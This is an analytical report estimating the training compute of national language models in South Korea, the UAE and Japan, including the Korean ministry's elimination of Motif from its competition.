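
All four teams released their second-round models with open weights in July 2026. The training compute in the table is calculated from each developer's own parameter and token counts.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Chips and time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion / 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 512 B200s, about 70 days | 1.7e24 |
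| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion / 37 billion | Not on model card | Not on model card | Uncertain; 2.2e23 per trillion tokens |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion / 15 billion | 11.9 trillion | B200s, 2 million chip-hours | 1.1e24 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion / 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 768 B200s available | 9.9e23 |

The 70 days for A.X K2 cover pretraining only, while Upstage's chip-hours probably cover much more than that.

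### A.X K2: choosing half the text

SK Telecom had no more computing power for A.X K2 than for its predecessor, A.X K1, and perhaps less. At 16-bit precision, 512 B200s can do only 6 percent more arithmetic in 70 days than 1,024 H200s in 75, but SK Telecom had expanded the earlier cluster by half. The company refers to a "tighter compute budget". It pretrained A.X K2 on 8.2 trillion tokens, 11 to 18 percent fewer than A.X K1, depending on which count for the older model is right.

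SK Telecom increased the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 256 but kept the number of active parameters the same, which let the model store more knowledge without adding many operations per token.

Training on all 16.2 trillion tokens that SK Telecom had collected would have taken about 138 days at the same speed, most of a six-month round. To select a subset, the company used a small language model to score every document from 0 to 4 for educational value. It set a separate threshold for each subject and lowered it in fields that depend on rare knowledge, so that they kept enough text.

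The selection cut English text the most. SK Telecom used 3.7 trillion of its 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text in the main training stage, compared with 1.1 trillion of its 1.4 trillion tokens of Korean. For a second stage of 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the thresholds and also scored text for difficulty.

SK Telecom credits better data for A.X K2's large gains over A.X K1. But it also changed the architecture, added much more programming and tool-use data, and generated new synthetic text with stronger models, so comparing the two models cannot show how much data selection contributed. The company does not consider the smaller dataset ideal and expects that more data would have improved the model further.

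### Solar Open 2: two very different estimates

Upstage made a similar cut, reducing a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion under a fixed compute budget, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). It then trained again on the best trillion and finished with about 0.9 trillion tokens that included many long documents. Training used 1.1e24 FLOP in total, about a quarter less than the first Solar Open, although the new model has two and a half times as many parameters. More than 80 percent of the text was English, even though Upstage presents the model as part of Korea's sovereign AI effort.

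More computation on the same text might not have helped much. The model's average score on more than 50 tests levelled off during the main stage and rose again only when Upstage switched to the trillion more strictly filtered tokens.

Upstage also got more out of each training token by changing the architecture. In trials on a model with 10 billion parameters, the most important change cut the tokens needed to reach a given prediction error by 17 percent. All the changes together cut the tokens needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 671 billion to 210 billion. Prediction error gives a more conservative estimate of the efficiency gain, because a small improvement in it can produce a large jump in a test score.

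Upstage started Solar Open 2 with 5.7 billion parameters, 2.3 percent of the total, copied from the first Solar Open and the rest set to random values. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, this reduced the tokens needed to reach an early target from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. That saving is negligible in a run of 12 trillion tokens, though the advantage was still growing at the end of the range that Upstage shows. Upstage had trained the earlier model itself, so the new run did not depend on another developer's parameters.

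Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B W4A8*, the model card for a compressed version, gives a figure of 2 million chip-hours, which suggests a much larger run. SK Telecom pretrained A.X K2 with 1.5 times as many operations in only about 860,000 chip-hours on the same type of chip. If Upstage spent all its chip-hours on pretraining, it used less than 7 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput. At the 24 percent that SK Telecom achieved, 2 million chip-hours would amount to 3.9e24 FLOP.

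The most likely explanation is that the chip-hours include post-training. Upstage used reinforcement learning to train twelve specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, programming and office work, then taught a single model to imitate all twelve. The hours may also include experiments. The token-based estimate of 1.1e24 FLOP is therefore reliable for pretraining, but it probably understates the computation used to develop the finished model.

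### K-EXAONE 2.0: a larger model built from a smaller one

*K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that LG "upcycled" K-EXAONE, reusing its trained parameters in a larger network, rather than training a new model from scratch. LG made the network deeper and wider, which more than tripled its parameters to 750 billion, and then continued pretraining.

The model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, has no figures for tokens, chips or training time. At 37 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens of further training would take 2.2e23 FLOP. If LG used 768 B200s for 100 days at 24 percent utilisation, it could have performed about 3.6e24 FLOP. This is a rough ceiling for the second-round training, and it would be too low if LG added its own chips. It excludes the computation used to train the original K-EXAONE, which also counts as Korean because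 LG trained that model too.

LG AI Research calls K-EXAONE 2.0 the largest foundation model developed in Korea, which is true by total parameters. Its average score across 24 benchmarks rose from 63.3 to 70.1, with the gains mainly in programming and handling long documents. By LG's own figures, its score fell from 83.8 to 83.5 on one general knowledge test and from 80.7 to 78.4 on one mathematics competition.

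### Motif 3: the smallest of the measurable runs

Motif used slightly less pretraining compute than Upstage. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives 13.2 billion active parameters and about 12.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.9e23 FLOP. That would take about four weeks on 768 B200s at 24 percent utilisation. Motif joined in February and released the model in July, so it had time for the run even if its chips were much less efficient than SK Telecom's. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

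Motif's token count slightly understates how much text it used, because Motif designed a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that can treat common phrases such as "of the" as a single token. Motif estimates that the tokenizers of several leading developers would have divided the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. The model thus learned from more text for the same number of operations. Upstage designed its tokenizer for Korean and reports that foreign tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text.

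### Why the ministry eliminated Motif

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had not. This surprised many people because Motif 3 had done best on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of subjects such as scientific reasoning, programming and office work. Motif 3 scored 47, Solar Open 2 scored 37, A.X K2 scored 35 and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. The ministry said that Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China.

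According to 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, the index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, supplied the other 15. Motif complained that the ministry's formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. A four-point gap results from treating the index scores as percentages of the 25 points, which gives Motif 11.75 points for its 47 percent and LG 7.75 for its 31 percent. If the ministry had given the leader all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, the gap would have been 8.5 points.

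The agency's tests seem to have done little to separate the teams. The average benchmark score was 22.5 out of 40. By the same calculation, 9.4 of those points came from the index, which leaves an average of 13.1 out of 15 on the agency's tests. The gap between the best and worst teams was 4.0 points, both across all 40 points and on the index alone.

Motif could easily lose a lead of that size in the expert assessments and user tests. Kan and colleagues report that it came last in both. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert assessments and 5.0 points apart in the user tests, so Motif's deficit to the leading team in the user tests was larger than its benchmark lead over the weakest team.

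The ministry said it wanted models people would use. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, praised Motif's technology but said it had rated lower on usability and applicability. By contrast, he and his colleagues could point to SK Telecom's large commercial services and Upstage's integration with the internet portal Daum. The ministry said the participants had agreed to the criteria, which it had announced publicly. It kept the teams' individual scores private to avoid harming the companies. An industry source warned that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and the ministry said it was looking for signs of this.

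Motif announced on 27 August that it had filed a formal objection. It asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, explain the experts' ratings and say whether users had known whose model they were testing. Kan and colleagues say users did know, which may have favoured the better-known companies. Ten outside experts had also graded the teams on criteria such as future plans and "ecosystem impact", and Kan and colleagues think some of these criteria suited large companies. They also heard that the experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That would be an odd reason to mark Motif down, because the competition requires every team to publish its technology.

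The result looks consistent with the scoring rules, and a government has good reason to care whether businesses and the public can use the models it pays for. The user tests are the weakest part of the ministry's case. When testers know the brands, their ratings reflect the companies' reputations as well as the models' quality. The user tests also had the widest gap of the three categories, but outsiders cannot tell whether those tests decided the outcome without seeing the individual scores.

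The ministry promised to rule on the objection within 15 days. The ruling was unlikely to change which teams took part in the third round, because Motif had said it wanted more transparency and was not seeking to re-enter the competition.

### What the remaining teams could train

If each remaining team used its whole cluster of 1,000 B200s for pretraining, it could perform about 3.3e24 operations in 70 days at 24 percent utilisation. That would be twice the training compute of A.X K2.

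All 3,000 chips together could perform about 9.8e24 operations in the same time, not far below the estimate for Mistral Large 4. South Korea could therefore have trained one model at nearly that scale with the chips it divided among its teams. Dividing them made each run smaller, but it gave the government several groups of engineers who have trained a large model, and results it could compare. The government also found Motif, which was not among its original five choices. A single run would have committed all the chips to one set of technical decisions, and the first-round results did little to predict which company would do best on the index in the second round.

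The ministry planned to choose two winners at the end of 2026. But in August it had not yet fixed the scoring for the third round and was considering whether to continue the project afterwards. It was also reviewing a separate programme for frontier-level models, which might absorb or reshape the competition. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, acknowledged on 27 August that AI was changing so quickly that the ministry had to reconsider whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense.

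## How large are the training runs of the United Arab Emirates?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), like South Korea, has several developers training models, but it does not run a contest to eliminate the weakest. The largest training run they have documented used about 6.3e24 FLOP and produced K2-V2, a university's model from December 2025. That is nearly four times the compute of SK Telecom's A.X K2, an unrelated model, and about half the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. The Emirati figures are more certain than Mistral's because the UAE developers have published parameter and token counts for most of their large models.

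### Who owns the three developers

All three developers are in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a state laboratory. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes it as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi's government founded and funds, makes the K2 models. The university's Institute of Foundation Models dates from May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026).

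Inception, a subsidiary of the company G42, makes the Arabic-centred Jais models with Cerebras, an American chip company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, and its shareholders include Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala.

These divisions are not strict. MBZUAI worked on both the first Jais and Jais 2, and G42 and Cerebras helped make one of the K2 models. None of the three seems to have published what a training run cost, so it is unknown how much of the money was public.

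### Falcon 180B

The Technology Innovation Institute began developing Falcon in August 2022 and started training in December. It trained its largest model, Falcon 180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly English web text. The model has 180 billion parameters, all of them active. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute comes to an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives the developers' own total as 43,500 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.76e24 FLOP. One petaFLOP/s-day is 1e15 operations per second sustained for a day. The match with the formula is only limited support for the estimate, because the developers probably used the same formula. Their totals for the two smaller Falcon models also agree with it almost exactly.

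The institute trained the model on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and rented up to 4,096 of them from Amazon's cloud service. At full theoretical speed, 4,096 chips would have taken 34 days. At a typical utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, they would have taken 68 to 113 days. The real run probably took longer, because the team could add machines during training and so may not have used all 4,096 from the start.

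To save money, the institute chose the cheaper version of the A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory, and network links a quarter as fast as those in the best clusters of the time. It wrote its own training software to cope with the slow links.

Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large, based on their own tests, in which it came close to PaLM 2 Large on a set of language tasks. They also called it the largest openly documented pretraining run, a narrower claim that is easier to accept. Frontier training runs in 2023 were already several times larger, but their developers had not publicly documented them.

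### Smaller Falcons, longer training

The institute never released another model of that size. Falcon 2 (2024) had 11 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on a little over 5 trillion tokens, using about 3.5e23 FLOP. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in late 2024, had 10 billion parameters. To make it, the institute trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it, and trained it on another 2 trillion, using about 7e23 FLOP in total.

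Falcon-H1 (2025) is the exception. Its largest version has 34 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Falcon 180B (2023), but the institute trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, five times as many. The formula gives 3.7e24 FLOP, within 3 percent of the figure for Falcon 180B. The formula's error is larger than that, so the two runs are best treated as equal. The institute's largest training run therefore did not grow between 2023 and 2025.

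Almazrouei and colleagues had already explained the case for smaller models in their 2023 paper. A developer trains a model once but runs it every time someone uses it, and each additional parameter makes it more expensive to run. They noted that it may therefore be worth training a small model for longer than is strictly efficient, to reduce the running cost. Falcon 180B typically needed a server with eight A100s, while the 7-billion-parameter version ran on a consumer laptop chip.

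*Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presented the newest release, a model for the Emirati dialect, in October 2026. The model has 7 billion parameters, according to Al-Ittihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). It would need 90 trillion training tokens to match Falcon 180B's training compute, so its training run cannot plausibly be the institute's largest.

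### K2: from 65 billion parameters to K2-V2

MBZUAI's first large model, K2-65B, came out in 2024. The university made it with the American company Petuum and trained it from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 480 A100s, according to GCC AI Research's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally*. The parameter and token counts give 5.5e23 FLOP. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the technical report, puts the model's training compute about 35 percent below that of Meta's Llama 2 70B. This matches the 8.4e23 FLOP calculated for Llama 2 70B from its 2 trillion training tokens.

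K2-V2 took more than eleven times as much compute. It has 70 billion parameters, all active. MBZUAI pretrained it on 12.25 trillion tokens and then used another 2.7 trillion for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model learns from more selective text and longer passages. The formula gives 5.1e24 FLOP for pretraining and 6.3e24 for both stages. The true total is higher, because the formula undercounts the compute for long passages, and some of K2-V2's were 512,000 tokens long. Judging from the network's dimensions, this could add about a sixth.

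The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) describes how MBZUAI divided the work among its Nvidia H200s, which is enough to infer the number of chips. Each training step covered 1,200 passages, and each group of eight chips processed three of them, so there must have been 400 groups, or 3,200 chips. Pretraining on 3,200 chips would take 47 days at 40 percent utilisation and 78 days at 24 percent, so the token count is consistent with the hardware.

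Mistral trained Large 3, released in the same month, on slightly fewer chips of the same type. Judging by the estimates for the two runs, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi probably used at least as much computation to train a model as Europe's best-funded AI company did.

MBZUAI trained K2-V2 from scratch, but it relied heavily on foreign models for training text. It used a small Mistral model to write questions and answers for pretraining. For mid-training, it collected more than 250 million mathematical problems and used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to generate long solutions to them. K2-V2 scored zero on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, after pretraining and 47 percent after mid-training. Much of that gain presumably came from imitating the Chinese and American models' reasoning.

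### K2 Think changed its base

K2 Think is a separate line of reasoning models. MBZUAI and G42 built the first version in 2025 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had therefore already done almost all the computation behind this first version when it trained Qwen2.5.

K2 Think V2 starts from K2-V2 instead. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* calls it "fully sovereign" and says it was the first version open from pretraining data to final evaluation. The change of base makes its parameters Emirati from start to finish. However, it should not count as a second large run, because nearly all of its training compute went into training K2-V2.

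### K2-Horizon: the biggest model was not the biggest run

The newest large Emirati runs produced K2-Horizon, six models that MBZUAI released on 3 September 2026. The flagship is a mixture of experts with 375 billion parameters, of which about 24 billion are active. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.9 trillion of mid-training, which gives 2.4e24 FLOP. Supervised post-training on worked examples added 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent more.

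K2-Horizon 32B, a smaller member of the family, took 4.6e24 FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as the flagship. It activates all its parameters on every token, and MBZUAI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. MBZUAI (2026) announced the family as the largest fully open AI models in history, meaning that it had published the data and code along with the parameters. That may be right for total parameters, but K2-V2 was also fully open and took more training compute than either model, 2.6 times as much as the new flagship.

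| Model trained from scratch | Year | Parameters, total / active | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion / all | 15.0 trillion | 6.3e24 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 billion / all | 23.8 trillion | 4.6e24 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion / all | 3.5 trillion | 3.8e24 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 2025 | 34 billion / all | 18 trillion | 3.7e24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 375 billion / 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4e24 |
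| Jais 2 70B | 2025 | 70 billion / all | 2.2 trillion | 9.3e23 |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion / all | 1.4 trillion | 5.5e23 |

All the totals in the table come from the six-operation formula and the developers' own counts. They exclude post-training and discarded work, which was substantial for the K2-Horizon flagship. Its training error repeatedly jumped without warning, and MBZUAI usually responded by restarting from a saved copy of the model. In 40 cases it had to go back further than the latest copy. Near one difficult point, the run restarted from the same copy more than forty times before engineers moved it further back. If each of the 40 longer rewinds had been as long as the longest in its phase, the repeated work would have added 36 percent to pretraining. The real figure must be well below that, since most were presumably shorter, though the many short restarts add a little.

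MBZUAI used servers with eight H200s each, the same type it used for K2-V2, on a cluster that also ran other work. The number of chips and the cluster's location are unclear.

The flagship, K2 Horizon 375B, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). South Korea's Motif 3 had reached the same score a few weeks earlier with about 40 percent as much pretraining and mid-training compute.

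### Jais: a large model on little text

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the first Jais model, which Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras released in 2023. The model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 395 billion tokens, which comes to 3.1e22 FLOP. Some later Jais models were adaptations of Meta's Llama 2.

The partners returned to training from scratch with Jais 2. *Jais 2* (2026) reports 70 billion parameters, the same as K2-V2, but only about 2.2 trillion training tokens. The run took 9.3e23 FLOP, thirty times as much as the first Jais and about a seventh as much as K2-V2. The partners then trained the model further on Arabic and synthetic text, which added an unknown amount of compute.

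They did nearly all of this on Cerebras hardware, using Nvidia chips only for the last stage of reinforcement learning. Each Cerebras processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, a disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. The final runs used up to 64 Cerebras CS-2 systems in Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two supercomputers in California that Cerebras built with G42.

### Why the runs are small beside the data centres

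The largest documented Emirati training run produced K2-V2 on 3,200 chips, which draw at most 700 watts each. That is 2.2 megawatts in total, and perhaps 5 megawatts with servers, network and cooling, or about a thousandth of the 5 gigawatts that Abu Dhabi is planning for one data-centre campus.

The simplest explanation is that the campus is mainly for other people's models. G42 is building the campus's first large section for OpenAI, and a country can profit from renting out computing power without training models itself. This explains why spending on data centres is a poor guide to the size of domestic training runs, but not why those runs stopped growing when they did.

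American export licences, which limit how many advanced chips the UAE can import, are a weaker explanation for the size of the runs so far. Falcon 180B was trained on Amazon's cloud and Jais 2 in California, so neither depended on importing chips. MBZUAI also had enough hardware for a larger run. Its 3,200 H200s could have performed 1e25 operations in three months at 40 percent utilisation, or five months at 24 percent. Licences may matter more for a run ten times that size.

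A shortage of Arabic text does not appear to have limited the size of these runs. Arabic made up only about 2 percent of K2-V2's pretraining data, so MBZUAI was willing to train mostly on English. For Jais 2, the token budget seems to have been a tighter constraint than the supply of Arabic. The developers' trials favoured one part Arabic to two parts English web text. At that ratio, with the other ingredients unchanged, using all 624 billion Arabic tokens would have required a run of about 3.1 trillion tokens. They instead raised the share of Arabic to 28 percent, which fitted all of it into 2.2 trillion.

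The best-supported explanation is that the developers preferred several moderate runs to one large one. The six K2-Horizon models took about 9.2e24 FLOP in total, twice as much as the largest of them and 1.5 times as much as K2-V2. MBZUAI trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens, partly so that researchers could compare models of different sizes and designs, and it designed the smallest for phones. This is a reasonable use of a university's computing budget and resembles the Technology Innovation Institute's preference for models that are cheap to run.

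MBZUAI did most of the recent training, so the division between developers matters less. K2-V2, K2-Horizon and Jais 2 took about 1.6e25 FLOP in total, more than the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. MBZUAI's own models account for 94 percent of that total. The university could probably have trained a single model on the scale of Mistral's flagship if it had given up most of the others.

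## What has Japan trained from scratch?

Japan's largest documented training run used about 2.3e24 FLOP and produced LLM-jp-4 33B, which a public research institute released in August 2026. The run used slightly more compute than any of South Korea's measurable runs, a little over a third as much as the Emirati K2-V2, and about a fifth of the best estimate for Mistral Large 4. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists Japan among the countries whose from-scratch projects aim at the frontier. None of Japan's runs so far has come close to the frontier, but in 2026 the government committed up to 1 trillion yen to a new company that could train far larger models.

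### LLM-jp, the public consortium

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo organises LLM-jp, an open community of researchers from universities and companies. LLM-jp's first model, from 2023, had 13 billion parameters. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) puts the model's training text at 300 billion tokens, which implies 2.3e22 FLOP of training compute.

The December 2024 flagship, LLM-jp-3 172B, took more than ninety times as much compute. It has 172 billion parameters, all active, and NII trained it on 2.1 trillion tokens, according to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*. The formula gives 2.2e24 FLOP. About 0.4 trillion of the tokens came from a second pass over Japanese text.

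NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* describes two early models, trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens, that performed poorly because of problems with the training settings. If NII trained the second model by continuing the first and then started again, the abandoned run used 1.4e24 FLOP, two-thirds as much as the successful one.

For the next generation, LLM-jp-4, NII trained smaller models on much more text. The first two came out in April 2026. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes one model with 8.6 billion parameters, all active, and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. NII trained each on about 11.7 trillion tokens, so the runs took 6.1e23 and 2.7e23 FLOP, respectively.

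The larger LLM-jp-4 33B followed in the summer. Training began in September 2025 and was due to end in late August 2026, according to the schedule that NII's director-general, Sadao Kurohashi, gave an education ministry committee in July, in 黒橋 (2026), *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*. The model was out by 24 August, according to 村田 (2026), *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか 「27BパラメータでOpus 4.6超え」も*. NII used the same recipe of 11.7 trillion tokens. *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), NII's announcement of an update with better post-training, gives the model's size as 33.2 billion parameters. Those two figures imply 2.3e24 FLOP, only 8 percent more than LLM-jp-3 172B, so NII's largest run has hardly grown since 2024.

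### Why NII's runs stayed small

NII had enough chips for a much larger training run. Kurohashi (黒橋) lists 1,528 Nvidia H200s on ABCI, a public supercomputer, from mid-April 2025 to March 2026. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, they could have performed between 1.1e25 and 1.8e25 FLOP, about as much as Mistral Large 4 took. The three LLM-jp-4 models together used 3.2e24 FLOP, part of it in the following year.

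NII used some of the remaining chip time to train 13 trial models to help it choose the mix of training text. Each had 7.7 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The trials took 2.4e23 FLOP, nearly as much as the finished mixture-of-experts model. NII also published 251 models in the fiscal year to March 2026, and many people in the consortium shared the machines. NII may not always have used its full allocation.

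The training method limited the speed of a single run. After each batch of text, the chips must combine their results before training can continue, so a small batch keeps only a limited number of chips busy. Liu and colleagues found the model learned more per token from smaller batches. A batch of 256 passages was the best they tried but too small to use their chips efficiently, so they settled on 512 for the first phase of the 8.6-billion-parameter model. Spread over almost a year, the LLM-jp-4 33B run would have needed only about 200 to 330 H200s.

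Japanese text was scarcer than English text. NII collected 19.5 trillion tokens, about 700 billion of them Japanese, according to its *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. Sampling every source equally would have made the training text 91 percent English and 3.5 percent Japanese. NII sampled Japanese text more heavily, and its published sampling weights imply a Japanese share of about 16 percent in the first phase.

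NII was stricter than most national developers about help from foreign models. It excluded training text made with OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, because their terms might restrict what others could do with the result. It also rebuilt two well-known datasets that had relied on Llama, though it used other foreign models to do so. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded web pages, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b rewrote mathematical ones.

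On a multiple-choice test of Japanese culture, NII's LLM-jp-4 mixture-of-experts model scored 55 percent, against 34 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 21 percent for Qwen3-8B. NII wrote the test and compared its model only with other small ones, but the result supports the argument that a country's own model can answer questions about that country more accurately than foreign models.

### The run in progress

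NII began training a bigger mixture-of-experts model in July 2026, with 305 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active. It is using 256 Nvidia B200s at SAKURA Internet, a Japanese cloud company, and plans to finish by the end of March 2027. If NII uses the same 11.7 trillion tokens, the run will take 2.0e24 FLOP, slightly less than LLM-jp-4 33B took.

The chips could do more than that. Over about 260 days, they could perform 3.1e24 operations at 24 percent utilisation or 5.2e24 at 40 percent, enough to train the model on 18 to 30 trillion tokens. The finished model will have nine times as many parameters as LLM-jp-4 33B, but its training compute could be between one and about two times as large.

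### Preferred Networks and SoftBank

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trains the PLaMo models from scratch. PLaMo-13B (2023) was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, 180 billion of them Japanese, using 1.2e23 FLOP. Its successor, PLaMo-100B (2024), has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2e24 FLOP.

Preferred Networks' newer models are smaller than PLaMo-100B. *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a survey of domestic models, lists PLaMo 2.2 Prime at 31 billion parameters. The latest version, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, went on sale on 27 October 2026. If it also has 31 billion parameters, the company would have had to train it on about 6.5 trillion tokens to match the training compute of PLaMo-100B. According to the company, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査*, PLaMo 3.1 Prime trailed every rival it was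 compared with in mathematics, programming and answering questions by web search.

The telecommunications company SoftBank makes the Sarashina models through its subsidiary SB Intuitions. The largest it trained directly from scratch, Sarashina2-70B (2024), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, using 8.8e23 FLOP. SB Intuitions then expanded it into a mixture of experts, Sarashina2-8x70B, and trained it further. The token count for that stage is unclear, so SoftBank's total training compute could be well above 8.8e23 FLOP.

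SoftBank has had the hardware for a much larger run. The same survey lists a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In 60 days, 4,000 of them could perform between 1.1e25 and 1.9e25 operations at 24 to 40 percent utilisation.

### Fugaku-LLM

A group of universities, companies and the research institute RIKEN trained Fugaku-LLM on 13,824 single-processor nodes of Fugaku, a public supercomputer in Kobe that uses Japanese-designed processors instead of GPUs. The model was released in May 2024. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens. That comes to 3.0e22 FLOP, less than 2 percent of what LLM-jp-3 172B used later that year. The run showed that Japan could train a language model without Nvidia's chips, but later Japanese developers mostly chose Nvidia.

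| Model trained from scratch | Released | Parameters, total / active | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 2026 | 33.2 billion / all | 11.7 trillion | 2.3e24 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 2024 | 172 billion / all | 2.1 trillion | 2.2e24 |
| PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 billion / all | about 2 trillion | 1.2e24 |
| Sarashina2-70B | 2024 | 70 billion / all | 2.1 trillion | 8.8e23 |
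| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion / all | 11.7 trillion | 6.1e23 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2026 | 32.1 billion / 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7e23 |
| Fugaku-LLM | 2024 | 13 billion / all | 0.38 trillion | 3.0e22 |

All the totals come from the six-operation formula and the developers' own counts.

### What a GENIAC grant buys

Many Japanese developers got their computing time through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. The economy ministry runs it with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. Companies and research institutes propose models, and the programme pays for cloud computing for the developers it selects. The first round lasted about six months in 2024 and supported ten developers.

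LLM-jp-3 172B is the clearest example of how much training a grant paid for. GENIAC supported the first 0.4 trillion tokens, trained on Google's cloud, and a grant from the education ministry paid for the rest at SAKURA Internet. The GENIAC part used 4.1e23 FLOP, 19 percent of the run. Only about 65 to 110 H100s could do that much computation in six months, though the GENIAC grant probably also paid for experiments and failed attempts.

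Preferred Networks also credits GENIAC with computing support for PLaMo-100B. If the grant covered all of that model's pretraining, it paid for 1.2e24 FLOP. A large first-round grant therefore probably allowed between 4e23 and 1.2e24 FLOP. That was enough to train a respectable model for 2024, but splitting the money among ten developers ruled out anything much bigger.

### Adapting foreign models instead

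Other Japanese developers start from foreign open-weight models. The best-known family is Swallow, which the Institute of Science Tokyo and the public research institute AIST make by continued pretraining, mostly of Meta's Llama models. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compared 35 models and found that the adapted Japanese ones were trained on 18 to 175 billion additional tokens of Japanese text, compared with 130 to 1,050 billion for the Japanese models trained from scratch.

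Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 175 billion tokens takes 7.4e22 FLOP. Meta used about 6.3e24 FLOP to train Llama 3 70B, which Swallow's developers adapted, on 15 trillion tokens. An adapted model of that size therefore took more than two and a half times as much computation as Japan's largest run from scratch, but the Japanese developer supplies only about 1 percent of it.

The drawback is that the result depends on the foreign base model. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* reports that Japanese models built on Mistral 7B and Alibaba's early Qwen models scored higher on average than the first Swallow, which was built on Llama 2. It attributes this to the newer foreign models already being better at Japanese.

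Some Japanese developers still build on foreign models instead of training from scratch. On 25 November 2026, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model made by further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its average test score was higher than that of an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026).

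The Japanese word for "domestic", *kokusan*, can blur the difference between the two approaches. For example, *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies* calls Rakuten AI 3.0 the largest open-weight domestic model. It has about 700 billion parameters, which would make it four times the size of LLM-jp-3 172B. But a model made by a Japanese company was not necessarily trained from scratch, so the table leaves it out.

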